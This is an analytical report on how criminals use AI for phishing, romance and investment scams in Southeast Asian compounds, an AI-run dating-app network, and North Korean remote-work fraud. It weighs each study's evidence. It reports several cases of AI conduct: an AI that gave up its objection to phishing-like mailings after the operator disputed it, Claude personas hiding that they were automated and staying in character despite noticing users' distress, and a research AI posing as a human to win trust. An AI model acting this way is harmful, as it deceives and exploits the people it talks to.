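Criminals can send phishing emails at scale without AI. On 1 June 2026, one criminal emailed more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. Some of the emails posed as sales executives asking for lists of unpaid customer invoices, and others as chief executives who wanted their salary paid into a new account. Microsoft attributes the scale to scripts that filled in names and recorded who opened each email, and does not mention AI. The criminal didn't research individuals, and wrote mostly to shared mailboxes, such as payroll departments'.

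### A mail platform that AI built and kept repairing

Cisco Talos recovered an unusually full record of AI building and running a mail system. In the five recorded sessions, the operator of a bulk-mail platform, who knew email well but programming poorly, handed nearly all the technical work to an AI.

The operator had tens of millions of email addresses, many of them old or apparently from other companies' customer lists, and wanted to know which still worked. The platform sent each address a harmless-looking notice about a privacy policy, then recorded whether the notice arrived and whether anyone opened it. Addresses confirmed to work were more valuable for later mailings. The operator's instructions were sometimes as short as "u do it", leaving the AI to inspect the server, choose a design, write the software and check the result.

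The platform worked badly. Mail providers check for a digital signature, known as DKIM, that identifies the domain responsible for a message. Google's monitoring page showed that 0.0% of the platform's mail passed this check on every recorded day. Gmail eventually began limiting how much of the mail it accepted. The platform also queued far more mail than it could deliver, and its dashboards sometimes loaded endlessly or crashed.

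The platform's statistics were also unreliable. One report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered. The platform was meant to find dead addresses, so a report with no failures was probably wrong. The operator noticed this, though a beginner might have taken the report for a success. In much of the record, the AI is repairing faults caused by its own earlier changes, and at one point the operator asked it to reconstruct who had changed what and when.

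The AI objected early on that the notices were close to phishing, because many recipients had no connection with the sender. It dropped the objection after the operator disputed it.

Talos documents address checking here but does not prove a theft. The AI also drafted a series of emails to promote a mobile game, but the logs do not show that anyone sent them. Talos judges that AI greatly extended what this operator could do, which is plausible because the operator could hardly have programmed the platform alone. But emails in the scripted June campaign passed the authentication checks that this platform failed, so having AI build the system did not guarantee an advantage over ordinary automation.

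### What the click experiments measured

The best-known figures on AI-written phishing come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which tested spear phishing, or phishing tailored to its target. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. For two of the groups, AI tools searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personal email. In one of those two groups, a human could correct the AI's work before the email went out.

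*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of personalised phishing so far, which tested 7,741 employees of a German university. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to send AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California.

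| Trial | Kind of email | Emails | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Reworked spam | about 25 | 12% |
| | Written by human experts | about 25 | 54% |
| | Personalised by AI | about 25 | 54% |
| | Personalised by AI, with human corrections | about 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| | Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| | Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
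| | Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Heiding and Lermen | Generic, written by AI | 268 | 4.5% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the emails personalised by AI, because they divide the clicks by emails sent. Their other three rates use emails delivered, as the table does throughout for their trial.)

The 2024 trial was too small to give precise rates. With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 70%. The participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easy for the AI to find the right person. The AI produced accurate and useful profiles in 88% of cases. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, so the trial does not show that AI matches an expert who researches each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen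 and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same trial and reports the same click rates for the same number of participants.

The figures have nevertheless spread widely. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) says that "we are seeing" click rates of 54% when phishers use AI, against roughly 12% for more traditional phishing. These match the rates from the 2024 trial and probably come from it, although Microsoft's wording suggests observations of real attacks. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* took the same numbers from an earlier Microsoft report, and its full headline compares AI's attempts with "human ones". In the trial, however, human experts did exactly as well as AI, and the 12% rate was for a reworked spam email.

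The German trial is much better evidence, but its main result also needs careful interpretation. Czybik and colleagues write that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, gives both "three times" and 2.4 times, apparently depending on which generic email is used for comparison.

A fairer comparison gives a smaller effect. The AI could personalise emails only for employees with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to some employees with public information, in groups of about 100. Between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked on the AI's generic email, depending on how much information was available, or about 6.8% on average. Among employees with public information, personalisation therefore raised the click rate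 of AI-written emails by about half, and the personalised emails had roughly twice the click rate of the generic email written by people. Both estimates are rough because the groups were small, and the emails also differed in subject (one was a password reset and the other a survey).

More information about a target did not make the AI's personalized emails more effective. Employees with the longest public profiles clicked on 6.3% of them, compared with more than 12% for other employees. Those with long profiles may be more wary, or the AI may have used the extra information poorly.

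The senior phishing researcher who wrote personal emails by hand did far better than the AI but needed seven minutes for each one. At a click rate of 24.2%, that is about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The AI should therefore be the better choice for a phisher willing to target any employee, but not for one who wants a particular finance director.

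BIFOLD argues that real attacks would succeed more often than those in the trial, because the researchers used simple models and had warned the staff in advance. Both points are fair, and the models used are now well behind the best available. But the university also let the test emails past its spam filter, and criminals would find it harder to get theirs through.

Among the older volunteers, 12 of 108 clicked, or 11%. Reuters, in an account republished by Carrier Management (2025), compared this with the 5.8% of simulated phishing emails sent by clients of the security firm Proofpoint that fooled their employees. But the 11% is a share of volunteers, each of whom received up to three emails. Per email, the volunteers' rate was 4.5%, slightly lower than the employees', even though reporters had picked the nine emails that seemed most likely to work from several dozen. The trial included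 no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made any difference.

Click rates for company staff can be much higher. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial by Weinz and colleagues, covering more than 36,000 people, in which rates for AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Results range from about 4% to more than 50%, so the audience and the pretext seem to matter at least as much as whether AI wrote the email.

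### Why a click is not a loss

Heiding and Lermen describe the volunteers who clicked as "compromised", but the link only opened a web page telling them they had taken part in a study. For a real scam to succeed, the victim would still have had to enter a password or card number, and the criminal would have had to use it before anyone stopped them. One of the volunteers, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had entered his card details in a real scam the previous Christmas to pay a supposed delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

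Researchers have good reason to end phishing trials when the target clicks a link, since going further would mean collecting real passwords. Some stop even earlier. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 study, asked people how suspicious they found AI-written emails, because sending such emails to the people they targeted would have raised substantial ethical concerns. As a result, the trials provide a good deal of evidence about the part of the crime that is easiest to automate, but almost none about how much the crime earns.

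### From a captured password to money

AI can help criminals more with sorting and testing stolen passwords than with collecting them, which takes little more than a form on a fake page that saves what the victim types. The French-speaking operator in Talos's collection, who stole passwords and keys from web servers, used AI-built software to test logins against the services they belonged to. The operator's notes list 138 mail-server logins, all supposedly confirmed as working. A phisher could use these logins to send mail from a real company's account, although the operator did not get them by phishing.

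Many services ask for a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a one-time code, but a fake page can ask for the code as well. A passkey is harder to steal because the user's device will use it only with the genuine website. An employee who is fooled by a perfectly written email and follows the link therefore has no passkey to give away. Microsoft (2026), in the summary of its latest Digital Defense Report, counts passkeys and other phishing-resistant sign-in methods among the best safeguards. They work equally well whether AI or a person wrote the email.

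A criminal who gets into an account still needs something worth taking, such as access to a payroll system or a mailbox full of invoices. The phisher may not be the one who exploits it. The full report by Microsoft (2026) describes a criminal economy in which some groups steal logins, others sell access and others commit the fraud.

Criminals can divert payments without stealing a password, by posing as an executive, employee or supplier and persuading someone to send money to the wrong account. Security firms count payment diversion as business email compromise, a term that also covers tricking staff into sending confidential documents. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attempts in the first quarter of 2026. Its monthly figures for the second quarter add up to about 16 million, but more than half of those came in April, when a few very large campaigns seem to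 have caused a brief surge. The figures don't measure how many people paid.

In Microsoft's figures for the second quarter, between 87% and 92% of opening emails contained only a generic remark, such as asking whether the recipient was at their desk. Only 3% to 8% asked for a particular payment or document. Criminals can write generic openings without a language model. AI could help much more once the recipient replies and the criminal has to sound like the chief executive for several messages, but the figures cover only the first email.

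If just one in 200 people reached by the June campaign had replied, the criminal would have had about 335 conversations to manage, many starting on the same afternoon. Tracking which emails were opened would have helped the criminal decide whom to pursue. An AI could draft the answers, but somebody would still have to deal with a payroll clerk who asked to speak to the executive.

Phone calls are a growing part of phishing. By the end of June 2026, weekly attempts to call employees through Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat and calling program, had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. The callers often pretended to be technical support. Microsoft also found that a growing share of these calls were rejected, went unanswered or ended quickly, partly because it had tightened the program's protections. Conversations therefore rose less than attempts did, and each conversation needs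 a convincing caller, whether a person or an AI voice.

After the criminal persuades the clerk, the diverted salary normally doesn't leave until payday, which may give the real employee or the bank time to notice the change. The criminal also needs an account that can receive the money, often a money mule's, and has to empty it before the employer asks for the payment back.

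## Romance, investment and job-task scams run by conversation

Romance, investment and job-task scammers have to keep a victim talking for days or weeks, often in a language they don't speak, whereas a phisher may need the victim to make only one mistake. Most of the labour is writing messages, which language models do well, and by 2025 scammers were routinely using the models for this. It is less clear how many workers the models have replaced, or whether victims pay more as a result.

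### From the first message to the last payment

OpenAI first described the ping, the zing and the sting in its June 2025 account of a task scam it called "Wrong Number". The scammers, who were probably in Cambodia, texted apparently random British phone numbers with offers of high pay for trivial work. One of the texts reached an OpenAI investigator. People who answered moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. One offer promised more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, although some sellers of likes charge less than $10 for a thousand.

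The mentor then encouraged recruits with talk of earnings and bonuses. Some received a small payment early on, which made the job look real. Recruits later had to put in their own money, such as a deposit of several hundred dollars or a "handling fee", to unlock larger rewards that did not exist. Some demanded refunds, so at least a few had probably paid, but OpenAI could not tell how many.

The scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate incoming messages into Chinese and their own replies into English, Spanish, Swahili or whatever other language the victim used. The standard welcome messages did not seem to come from ChatGPT, probably because every recruit got much the same text. The scammers needed the model once people started answering in their own words.

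In October 2025 OpenAI reported on scam networks likely based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation, but some groups were more ambitious. One Cambodian group had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of invented investment experts, then pasted in messages from targets and asked the model to continue the conversation in character.

Another Cambodian operation staged whole conversations in WhatsApp groups. A target who joined saw about half a dozen people discussing investments, including an "expert" and several investors with varying confidence. The scammers had written every part in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate the conversation in a single block. After WhatsApp banned some of the groups, the scammers told people that a competitor had falsely reported them.

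Staff at the Myanmar centre used ChatGPT partly to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some also asked it what penalties they would face if the police caught them.

OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. This doesn't show that the model prevents more losses than it helps cause, because the two counts measure different things. A single check can protect someone's savings, while a scammer may need hundreds of translated messages to defraud one person.

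### How "Date Bait" took its money

The fake dating agency that OpenAI named "Date Bait" was more automated. According to OpenAI, its chatbot receptionist sent the Indonesian men to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT worked alongside automated messages. They directed the men to a fake dating platform with profiles of supposedly available women and an AI-generated feed congratulating imaginary customers on their prizes.

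A "mentor" then took over and pressed each man to complete a series of "missions". Each mission required a larger payment than the last, for example to buy a VIP card or cover a hotel deposit. At the end, the scammers invented a fee to take one bigger sum, which they called the "kill". They blocked each victim once he had sent as much as he could.

ChatGPT also produced daily reports listing the staff assigned to each victim and the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end. The scammers worked out those sums themselves, whereas in the August 2025 extortion case Claude read the victims' accounts and proposed the demand.

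In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at early-2026 exchange rates it is about $1,200, so the conversion is probably a mistake. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

The chatbot's contribution is hard to judge because the men were already interested enough to respond to an advertisement for a dating and escort service. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertising was a key reason people engaged with the scam. More generally, it thinks the way a scam reaches people contributes significantly to its success, however much AI the scammers use.

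The same February 2026 report describes "False Witness", a recovery scam that probably also came from Cambodia. The scammers posed as at least six law firms and promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the victim's losses. They then asked for a 15% "service fee" before releasing the money they claimed to have recovered. They used ChatGPT to forge attorney records and membership cards, though here too they used it most often for translation. The FBI had issued a public warning about the scam.

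In July 2026, OpenAI reported that staff in the network around Poipet were still using AI to generate personas and translate chats. They were also using it to make images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Its users mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

### Who works in the compounds

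Many of these scams come from compounds, sites with offices and dormitories where criminal syndicates house their workers. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a report for the American non-profit C4ADS, reports that compounds across Southeast Asia and beyond hold hundreds of thousands of scammers. Some work there willingly, but many are victims of trafficking. *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes 16-hour days spent texting "hello" over and over.

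One of the trafficked workers, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, smuggled records out of a compound in Myanmar. *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), an Associated Press investigation republished by the Burmese news outlet DVB, reports that he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once while supervisors walked around with electric batons. He targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day, so he could have had long conversations with only a small fraction of them.

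*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how compounds divide the work. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims.

Low-level workers make the first contact and build trust, following scripts and playbooks. They ask early on about a target's job, family and investments, and drop people who have little money or seem suspicious. When a target trusts them enough, they hand the conversation to senior staff, who introduce the fake investment platform and take the money. Victims often see early profits and can withdraw some of them. When they try to withdraw money later, they face invented fees or frozen accounts.

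In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building. From this, Gressel and colleagues report that 87% of scam labour is routine conversation that a model could readily take over. Other compounds may divide their staff differently, and no one measured how much of these workers' daily work a model could do.

The interviews are better evidence of how workers used AI. From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages, asked for a translation or a reply, and pasted the answer into the chat. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

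A Kenyan man named Okindo described similar work. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal, *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), he had to find American real estate agents through their advertisements, and many of the workers used the free version of ChatGPT to write messages that drew people into fake cryptocurrency investments. Reuters could not confirm every detail, but an anti-trafficking group that helped rescue him confirmed he had been in a compound.

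None of the insiders described a scam in which AI handled all the trust-building. Some compounds were testing systems that let one worker answer several victims at once. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access to a model. They also said syndicates reserved the final stage for their most skilled people, since one mistake there could waste weeks of preparation.

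Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, partly because police can't raid a chatbot as they can a compound. That seems plausible, but the syndicates were still building places to house workers. The Associated Press found that at least 25 new compounds had gone up in Myanmar since a crackdown in the autumn of 2025. Some may have replaced sites that the authorities closed, but syndicates would have less reason to build if they expected to do without workers soon.

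### Scam software for sale

Scammers can use AI tools built by others, without an account with an AI developer. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers, which it had found through a tip from an independent researcher. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and gave them access to several AI models. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning the one best at emotionally intelligent replies, and used other models to improve profile pictures.

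A user could, for example, ask the bot for a compliment to send to a target. The service and its linked channels were mainly in Chinese, but it offered help with targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. As in translated chats, the AI did more than advise the scammer but did not run the conversation itself.

The figure of 10,000 shows strong demand for the bot, but not how many people its users defrauded. Some may have tried it once, and others may have run scams all day. Anthropic gives no figures for victims or income.

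Compounds can buy more elaborate software. Di Girolamo and the Associated Press studied two sets that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One translated conversations in more than 100 languages and included a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that could play a character with specialist knowledge. The other combined conversations from 15 messaging platforms, generated automatic replies and tracked targets as workers passed them to one another.

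The second set also helped managers monitor their workers. It took random screenshots of workers' computers and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. It could also track changes in the emotional tone of targets' replies, probably so that managers could judge whether a worker was making progress. Managers may therefore use AI to control forced workers more tightly before they use it to replace them.

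C4ADS examined the programs' code, which is good evidence of which models they used but not of how well they worked on victims. The companies marketed them as tools for Chinese businesses expanding abroad. The group behind the second set shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers. DVB, citing the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, reports that scammers who bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars. Nobody has shown how much they would have earned with ordinary translation software.

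### GTG-15001, a dating network with 4,700 AI personas

The largest documented case of AI holding the conversations by itself came from a Chinese app studio rather than a scam compound. The studio, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas exchanging roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

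An American user swiped through roughly three AI personas for every real person, with no way to tell them apart. The studio instructed the personas to hide that they were automated, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and move through a fixed series of conversational stages. The system also faked likes and profile visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

The real people were gig workers whom the studio recruited by invitation. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do. Seeing one match on video might reassure a user who doubted another. The studio paid these workers for each message, call and follow-back.

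Even the workers' own messages were partly automated. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. If the worker answered, the system held back Claude's reply. Another model made images for the profiles. The studio bought much of its access through Chinese resellers, so no single AI developer would have seen the whole system in its records.

Claude generated a large volume of text. Sending 2.36 million messages in two weeks would take about 234 people, each sending one message a minute for 12 hours a day without a day off. At two messages a minute, which might be realistic for someone choosing from suggested replies, it would take 117 people. At one message a minute and 40 hours a week, it would take about 490.

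These numbers measure the work involved. Without AI, the studio might have hired fewer people than that and run fewer apps or left more users waiting. The number of personas is a worse measure of labour, because one person can run dozens of profiles, as Koorimannil did.

The studio may still have employed many people, though Anthropic does not say how many. If the three-to-one mix applied to all its profiles, 4,700 AI personas would imply nearly 1,600 real ones. But the ratio describes what users saw in their feeds, and the same worker could appear in thousands of feeds, so the number of workers could be much lower.

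### Selling conversation instead of investments

GTG-15001, an app studio, charged users for conversation. Matching and messaging on its apps used up a quota, and users bought in-app coins to refill it. The studio could therefore profit from a chat that never led to a large transfer, whereas an investment scammer may spend weeks on unpaid conversation in the hope of one.

The app handled the payment, so a Claude persona only had to be pleasant enough for the user to keep writing. It did not have to persuade anyone to trust a strange trading platform or send money to an unknown account, a stage that scam compounds give to their most skilled staff.

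The sums per person were probably much smaller, though Anthropic doesn't report the studio's income. As a hypothetical example, if one in ten of the 25,000 users had spent $20 during those two weeks, the studio would have taken in $50,000. A single victim of an investment scam can lose that much. Gressel and colleagues found that losses in the scams they studied often reached tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

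The case therefore shows that AI can hold conversations on a huge scale when each one needs to bring in only a little money. It is weaker evidence that AI could take someone's life savings without human help. The harm could still be serious. Some users told the personas about grave illness or acute distress. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

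Part of the reason is that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. No single conversation showed that the paying user believed the other person was real.

Gressel and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested three filters that companies offer for detecting harmful text. One flagged 97.6% of tax-scam conversations but only 2% of romance scams, while OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance scams. For both filters, every flag on a romance scam was a false alarm over a harmless message.

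The test was difficult for the filters because the researchers had a model write the conversations and included only the friendly stages, before anyone mentioned a payment. A filter that judges one message at a time may have had nothing to detect. Investigators have a much better chance of detecting a scam if they can see hundreds of accounts sending similar messages, or an app's advertising and payment system.

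### Does AI win more trust than a person?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build the trust a scammer needs. They told volunteers that the study was about online relationships and involved texting two people every day for a week. One of the two was an AI, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and partly on GPT-4o, and the researchers had made it text like a person. Both partners followed plans based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

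The volunteers gave the AI higher overall trust scores than the human partners (p < 0.01). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners 18%.

Only 22 people finished the trial, so those percentages represent about ten people who did what the AI asked and four who did what the human asked. The researchers call the difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many people obeyed both partners. A standard test gives about a 3% probability of a gap this large by chance if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and about 18% if nobody obeyed both.

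The two partners also made different requests. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some volunteers may have preferred a productivity app. Randomly assigning which partner recommended which app would have been better.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Real scammers may have months of practice and, in a compound, may fear a beating if they fail. The researchers acknowledge that their human partners probably did worse than real scammers would. The trial therefore can't show that AI outperforms real scammers.

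The AI may have done well because it was attentive. Volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. One found talking to it "almost addictive". A worker with 100 other conversations can't give each person that much attention, so AI could have an advantage in a scam compound even if a skilled scammer with only one target would do better.

People also accepted an ordinary excuse when the AI forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one, but by then they knew to look for an AI.

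Several things limit how far the trial's results apply to real victims. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, though for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. The rest had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas most people who receive a scammer's first message never answer. Nobody was asked for money, only to install a free app, which is a much smaller commitment than sending a stranger $10,000. On the other hand, the trial may understate the risk, because the volunteers were mostly from a university community and probably more used to technology than many victims, and the two models are far behind the best of late 2026.

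### Do live video calls still need a person?

A victim who has been texting someone for weeks may want to see them on video. Scammers have long made excuses to avoid this, but software can now change a caller's face during a live call. According to interviews by Gressel and colleagues, brief calls using such software were routine by 2025.

Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* describes compounds recruiting "AI models", who are real people with good social skills, to appear on calls. Software changes their faces to match the persona in the photographs. One applicant, who said she was 24 and spoke four languages, wanted $7,000 a month.

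Lone scammers can hire similar help. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes a Telegram service that supplied women for video calls, along with voice recordings, on a monthly subscription. According to the site, people had previously offered to work as models for as much as $6,000 a month. These are asking prices, and scam bosses may pay less, but people would be unlikely to ask for that much if free software could do the job equally well.

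The price makes sense because a video call requires different skills from texting. A worker who is texting can paste a message into ChatGPT, wait for a translation and reply a minute later. On a call, the worker has to understand unexpected questions and answer at once, in the right language and with a suitable expression, and face-swapping doesn't help with any of this.

Real-time face-swapping lets scammers impersonate people they look nothing like. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) reports that romance scammers have used it to pose as a Dubai prince. Without it, they would have needed a convincing lookalike or had to rely on photographs and recorded clips. Seeing a famous face on a live video call is therefore no longer good evidence that the caller is genuine.

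A court case from October 2026 connects AI video to actual losses. Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026) reports that twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman admitted to a dating-app scheme that used AI-driven video. The scheme took $9 million from victims in 25 American states, Germany and Austria. The guilty pleas are much firmer evidence of theft than a scammer's boasts to a chatbot. But it is unclear how much of the money came from using AI video, since the victims may have been willing to pay before they saw any.

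GTG-15001 had its gig workers make the live calls, and used pre-recorded "video" when nobody was available. None of these cases shows software supplying the face, voice and conversation of a live scam call on its own. Such a call may still be possible. AI models can already hold a spoken conversation, so the difficulty may lie in adding a convincing face quickly enough to satisfy a suspicious victim.

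Even if calls still require a person, a compound may not need many callers. Someone who makes 20 short calls a day, six days a week, could call 120 victims once a week. Koorimannil was texting roughly that many people at one time, so a compound that automated its texting might need only one caller for each worker it replaced, and fewer if most victims never asked for a call. If software becomes able to handle the calls too, the asking prices for human "models" should be among the first things to fall.

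## North Korean workers in fraudulent remote jobs

Thousands of North Korean computer specialists work remotely for foreign companies that believe they have hired someone else. Many live in China or Russia and work in teams directed by the North Korean government. They use false, stolen or borrowed identities to evade international sanctions, and their pay helps fund North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), the government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of what they earn.

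A fraudulent employee has to keep the employer's trust, usually by doing the work. These workers therefore use AI much as honest staff do, which makes the misuse hard to spot.

### From persona to interview

A worker first needs a persona with a name, a work history and a face. In February 2025 OpenAI described people using ChatGPT to write résumés, online profiles and cover letters for invented applicants, often to suit a particular vacancy. They also invented referees to recommend the applicants.

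Microsoft (2026) gave more detail in March about a North Korean group it calls Jasper Sleet. Its members used AI to suggest names that suited a persona's nationality and to pick out the skills that job advertisements required. They used face-swapping software to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits. They sometimes used slightly different versions of one portrait for several personas, which a recruiter comparing the résumés might have noticed.

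By June 2025 some of these groups were partly automating their applications. OpenAI found people using scripts to produce résumés tailored to each job description, with consistent work histories. They had apparently hired contractors, some possibly in Africa, who used ChatGPT to complete applications and to ask about their pay. OpenAI could not establish anyone's nationality, but the behaviour matched what others had reported about North Korean schemes.

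North Korean teams still use people as well as automation to apply for jobs. In October 2026 the FBI reported that the teams were paying freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand for as many jobs as possible.

In job interviews, the people behind the personas appear to have used OpenAI's models to answer technical and behavioral questions. OpenAI did not see them use its speech tools. Microsoft found Jasper Sleet workers using voice-changing software to hide their accents.

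There is less evidence of workers faking a face during live interviews. Microsoft includes live video face-swapping in a general list of attackers' techniques, but its examples for Jasper Sleet concern documents, photographs and voices. Some of the people OpenAI caught in June 2025 had researched tools that might help them get through video identity checks, but OpenAI could not tell whether they succeeded. The FBI has found North Korean teams paying Americans to appear on camera or take part in interviews. Scam compounds also hire people for their video calls, so criminals still seem to find it worthwhile to pay people to help with live video.

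### Equipment, daily work and pay

Companies usually send new remote employees a laptop. A worker abroad who claims to live in the United States therefore needs someone there to receive the laptop, plug it in and keep it online. Officials call these helpers facilitators. A laptop farm is a place, often an ordinary home, where a facilitator keeps laptops running for workers abroad, who control them remotely.

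AI can help these schemes find facilitators, but a person still has to take delivery of the computer. OpenAI found people using ChatGPT to write posts recruiting laptop hosts and people willing to lend their identities for background checks. They also used it to research remote-working arrangements and to write small programs that kept a computer active.

Once hired, workers used ChatGPT to write code, fix faults and message colleagues. They also used it to make up excuses for avoiding video calls, working odd hours or logging in from the wrong country. Microsoft found that AI helped workers answer colleagues promptly and keep a consistent tone. Requests for help with an email look the same from honest and fraudulent employees.

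The salary has to go into a bank account that matches the persona, and someone then has to move the money abroad. The AI developers' reports on these schemes describe no use of AI in either step. The best evidence about pay comes from prosecutions of the people who received it.

### What Anthropic's figures cover

In August 2025 Anthropic published a breakdown of how suspected North Korean workers used Claude.

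| Use | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (the servers and databases behind a website or app) | 3% |

Anthropic judged about 80% of the workers' use to be consistent with having a job. The three programming categories add up to 90%, so some of the programming was probably for job applications, perhaps for coding tests or sample projects.

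The four categories add up to 100% but include nothing for emails or personas, even though Anthropic says the workers relied on Claude for both. Anthropic may have left these uses out or counted them under other headings. It also doesn't give the number of accounts or say whether the percentages refer to prompts, conversations or something else. The figures are good evidence that the workers used Claude mostly for programming, but not of how much of each job Claude did.

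### Could they do the job without AI?

According to Anthropic, these workers did not appear able to write or debug code, or communicate professionally, without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite institutions, which probably limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic argues that AI has effectively removed this limit.

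Anthropic labels all the examples in its report "simulated", as it did the ransom note in the extortion case, so they don't show how often real workers asked such questions. They do suggest serious gaps in knowledge. Someone asks how to use Outlook, what a standard database address means, and what a colleague meant by a cheerful message about a picnic. The database question is the most telling, because a foreign engineer might be puzzled by office small talk and still program well.

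Heavy use of AI is also weak evidence of dependence, since many competent programmers have a model write code that they could write themselves. It would be stronger evidence if the workers began failing at their jobs after Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic doesn't report whether this happened, and the workers may have switched to another company's model.

The accounts were probably not typical either. Anthropic found them through public reporting on the scheme and information from partners, so it started with people who had already left traces. More skilled workers may have hidden better and would have had less reason to ask basic questions. Anthropic could also easily have missed any who used AI tools supplied by their employers.

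Some of the accounts may not have belonged to North Koreans. The FBI reports that North Korean workers increasingly get a job and then pay a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, a fraction of the salary to do it. To Anthropic, a freelancer struggling with an unfamiliar task could look like an untrained North Korean. The freelancer's poor skills would not be evidence of whether North Korea still needs to train engineers.

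The United States and ten other countries still described the workers as skilled in a joint alert in July 2026, quoted in IANS's *South Korea, US, nine other countries issue joint alert* (2026). This is not strong evidence against Anthropic's account, because officials have used similar language for years and may just be repeating it.

Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that AI lets some North Korean workers keep programming jobs they would probably struggle to do alone. It does not establish that training no longer limits the scheme, since these workers may have joined trained engineers without replacing them. Establishing that would require data on how many workers North Korea deploys each year and how it trained them, which Anthropic does not provide.

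### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

The best-documented facilitator is Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how she helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a major television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. The scheme also defrauded two international companies, used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million.

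Chapman received the employers' laptops at home and kept them running, with notes showing which company and identity each was for. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home after a search in October 2023. She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

Some employers paid wages directly into her accounts, while others sent payroll cheques, which she forged in the names of the stolen identities. She then transferred the proceeds overseas.

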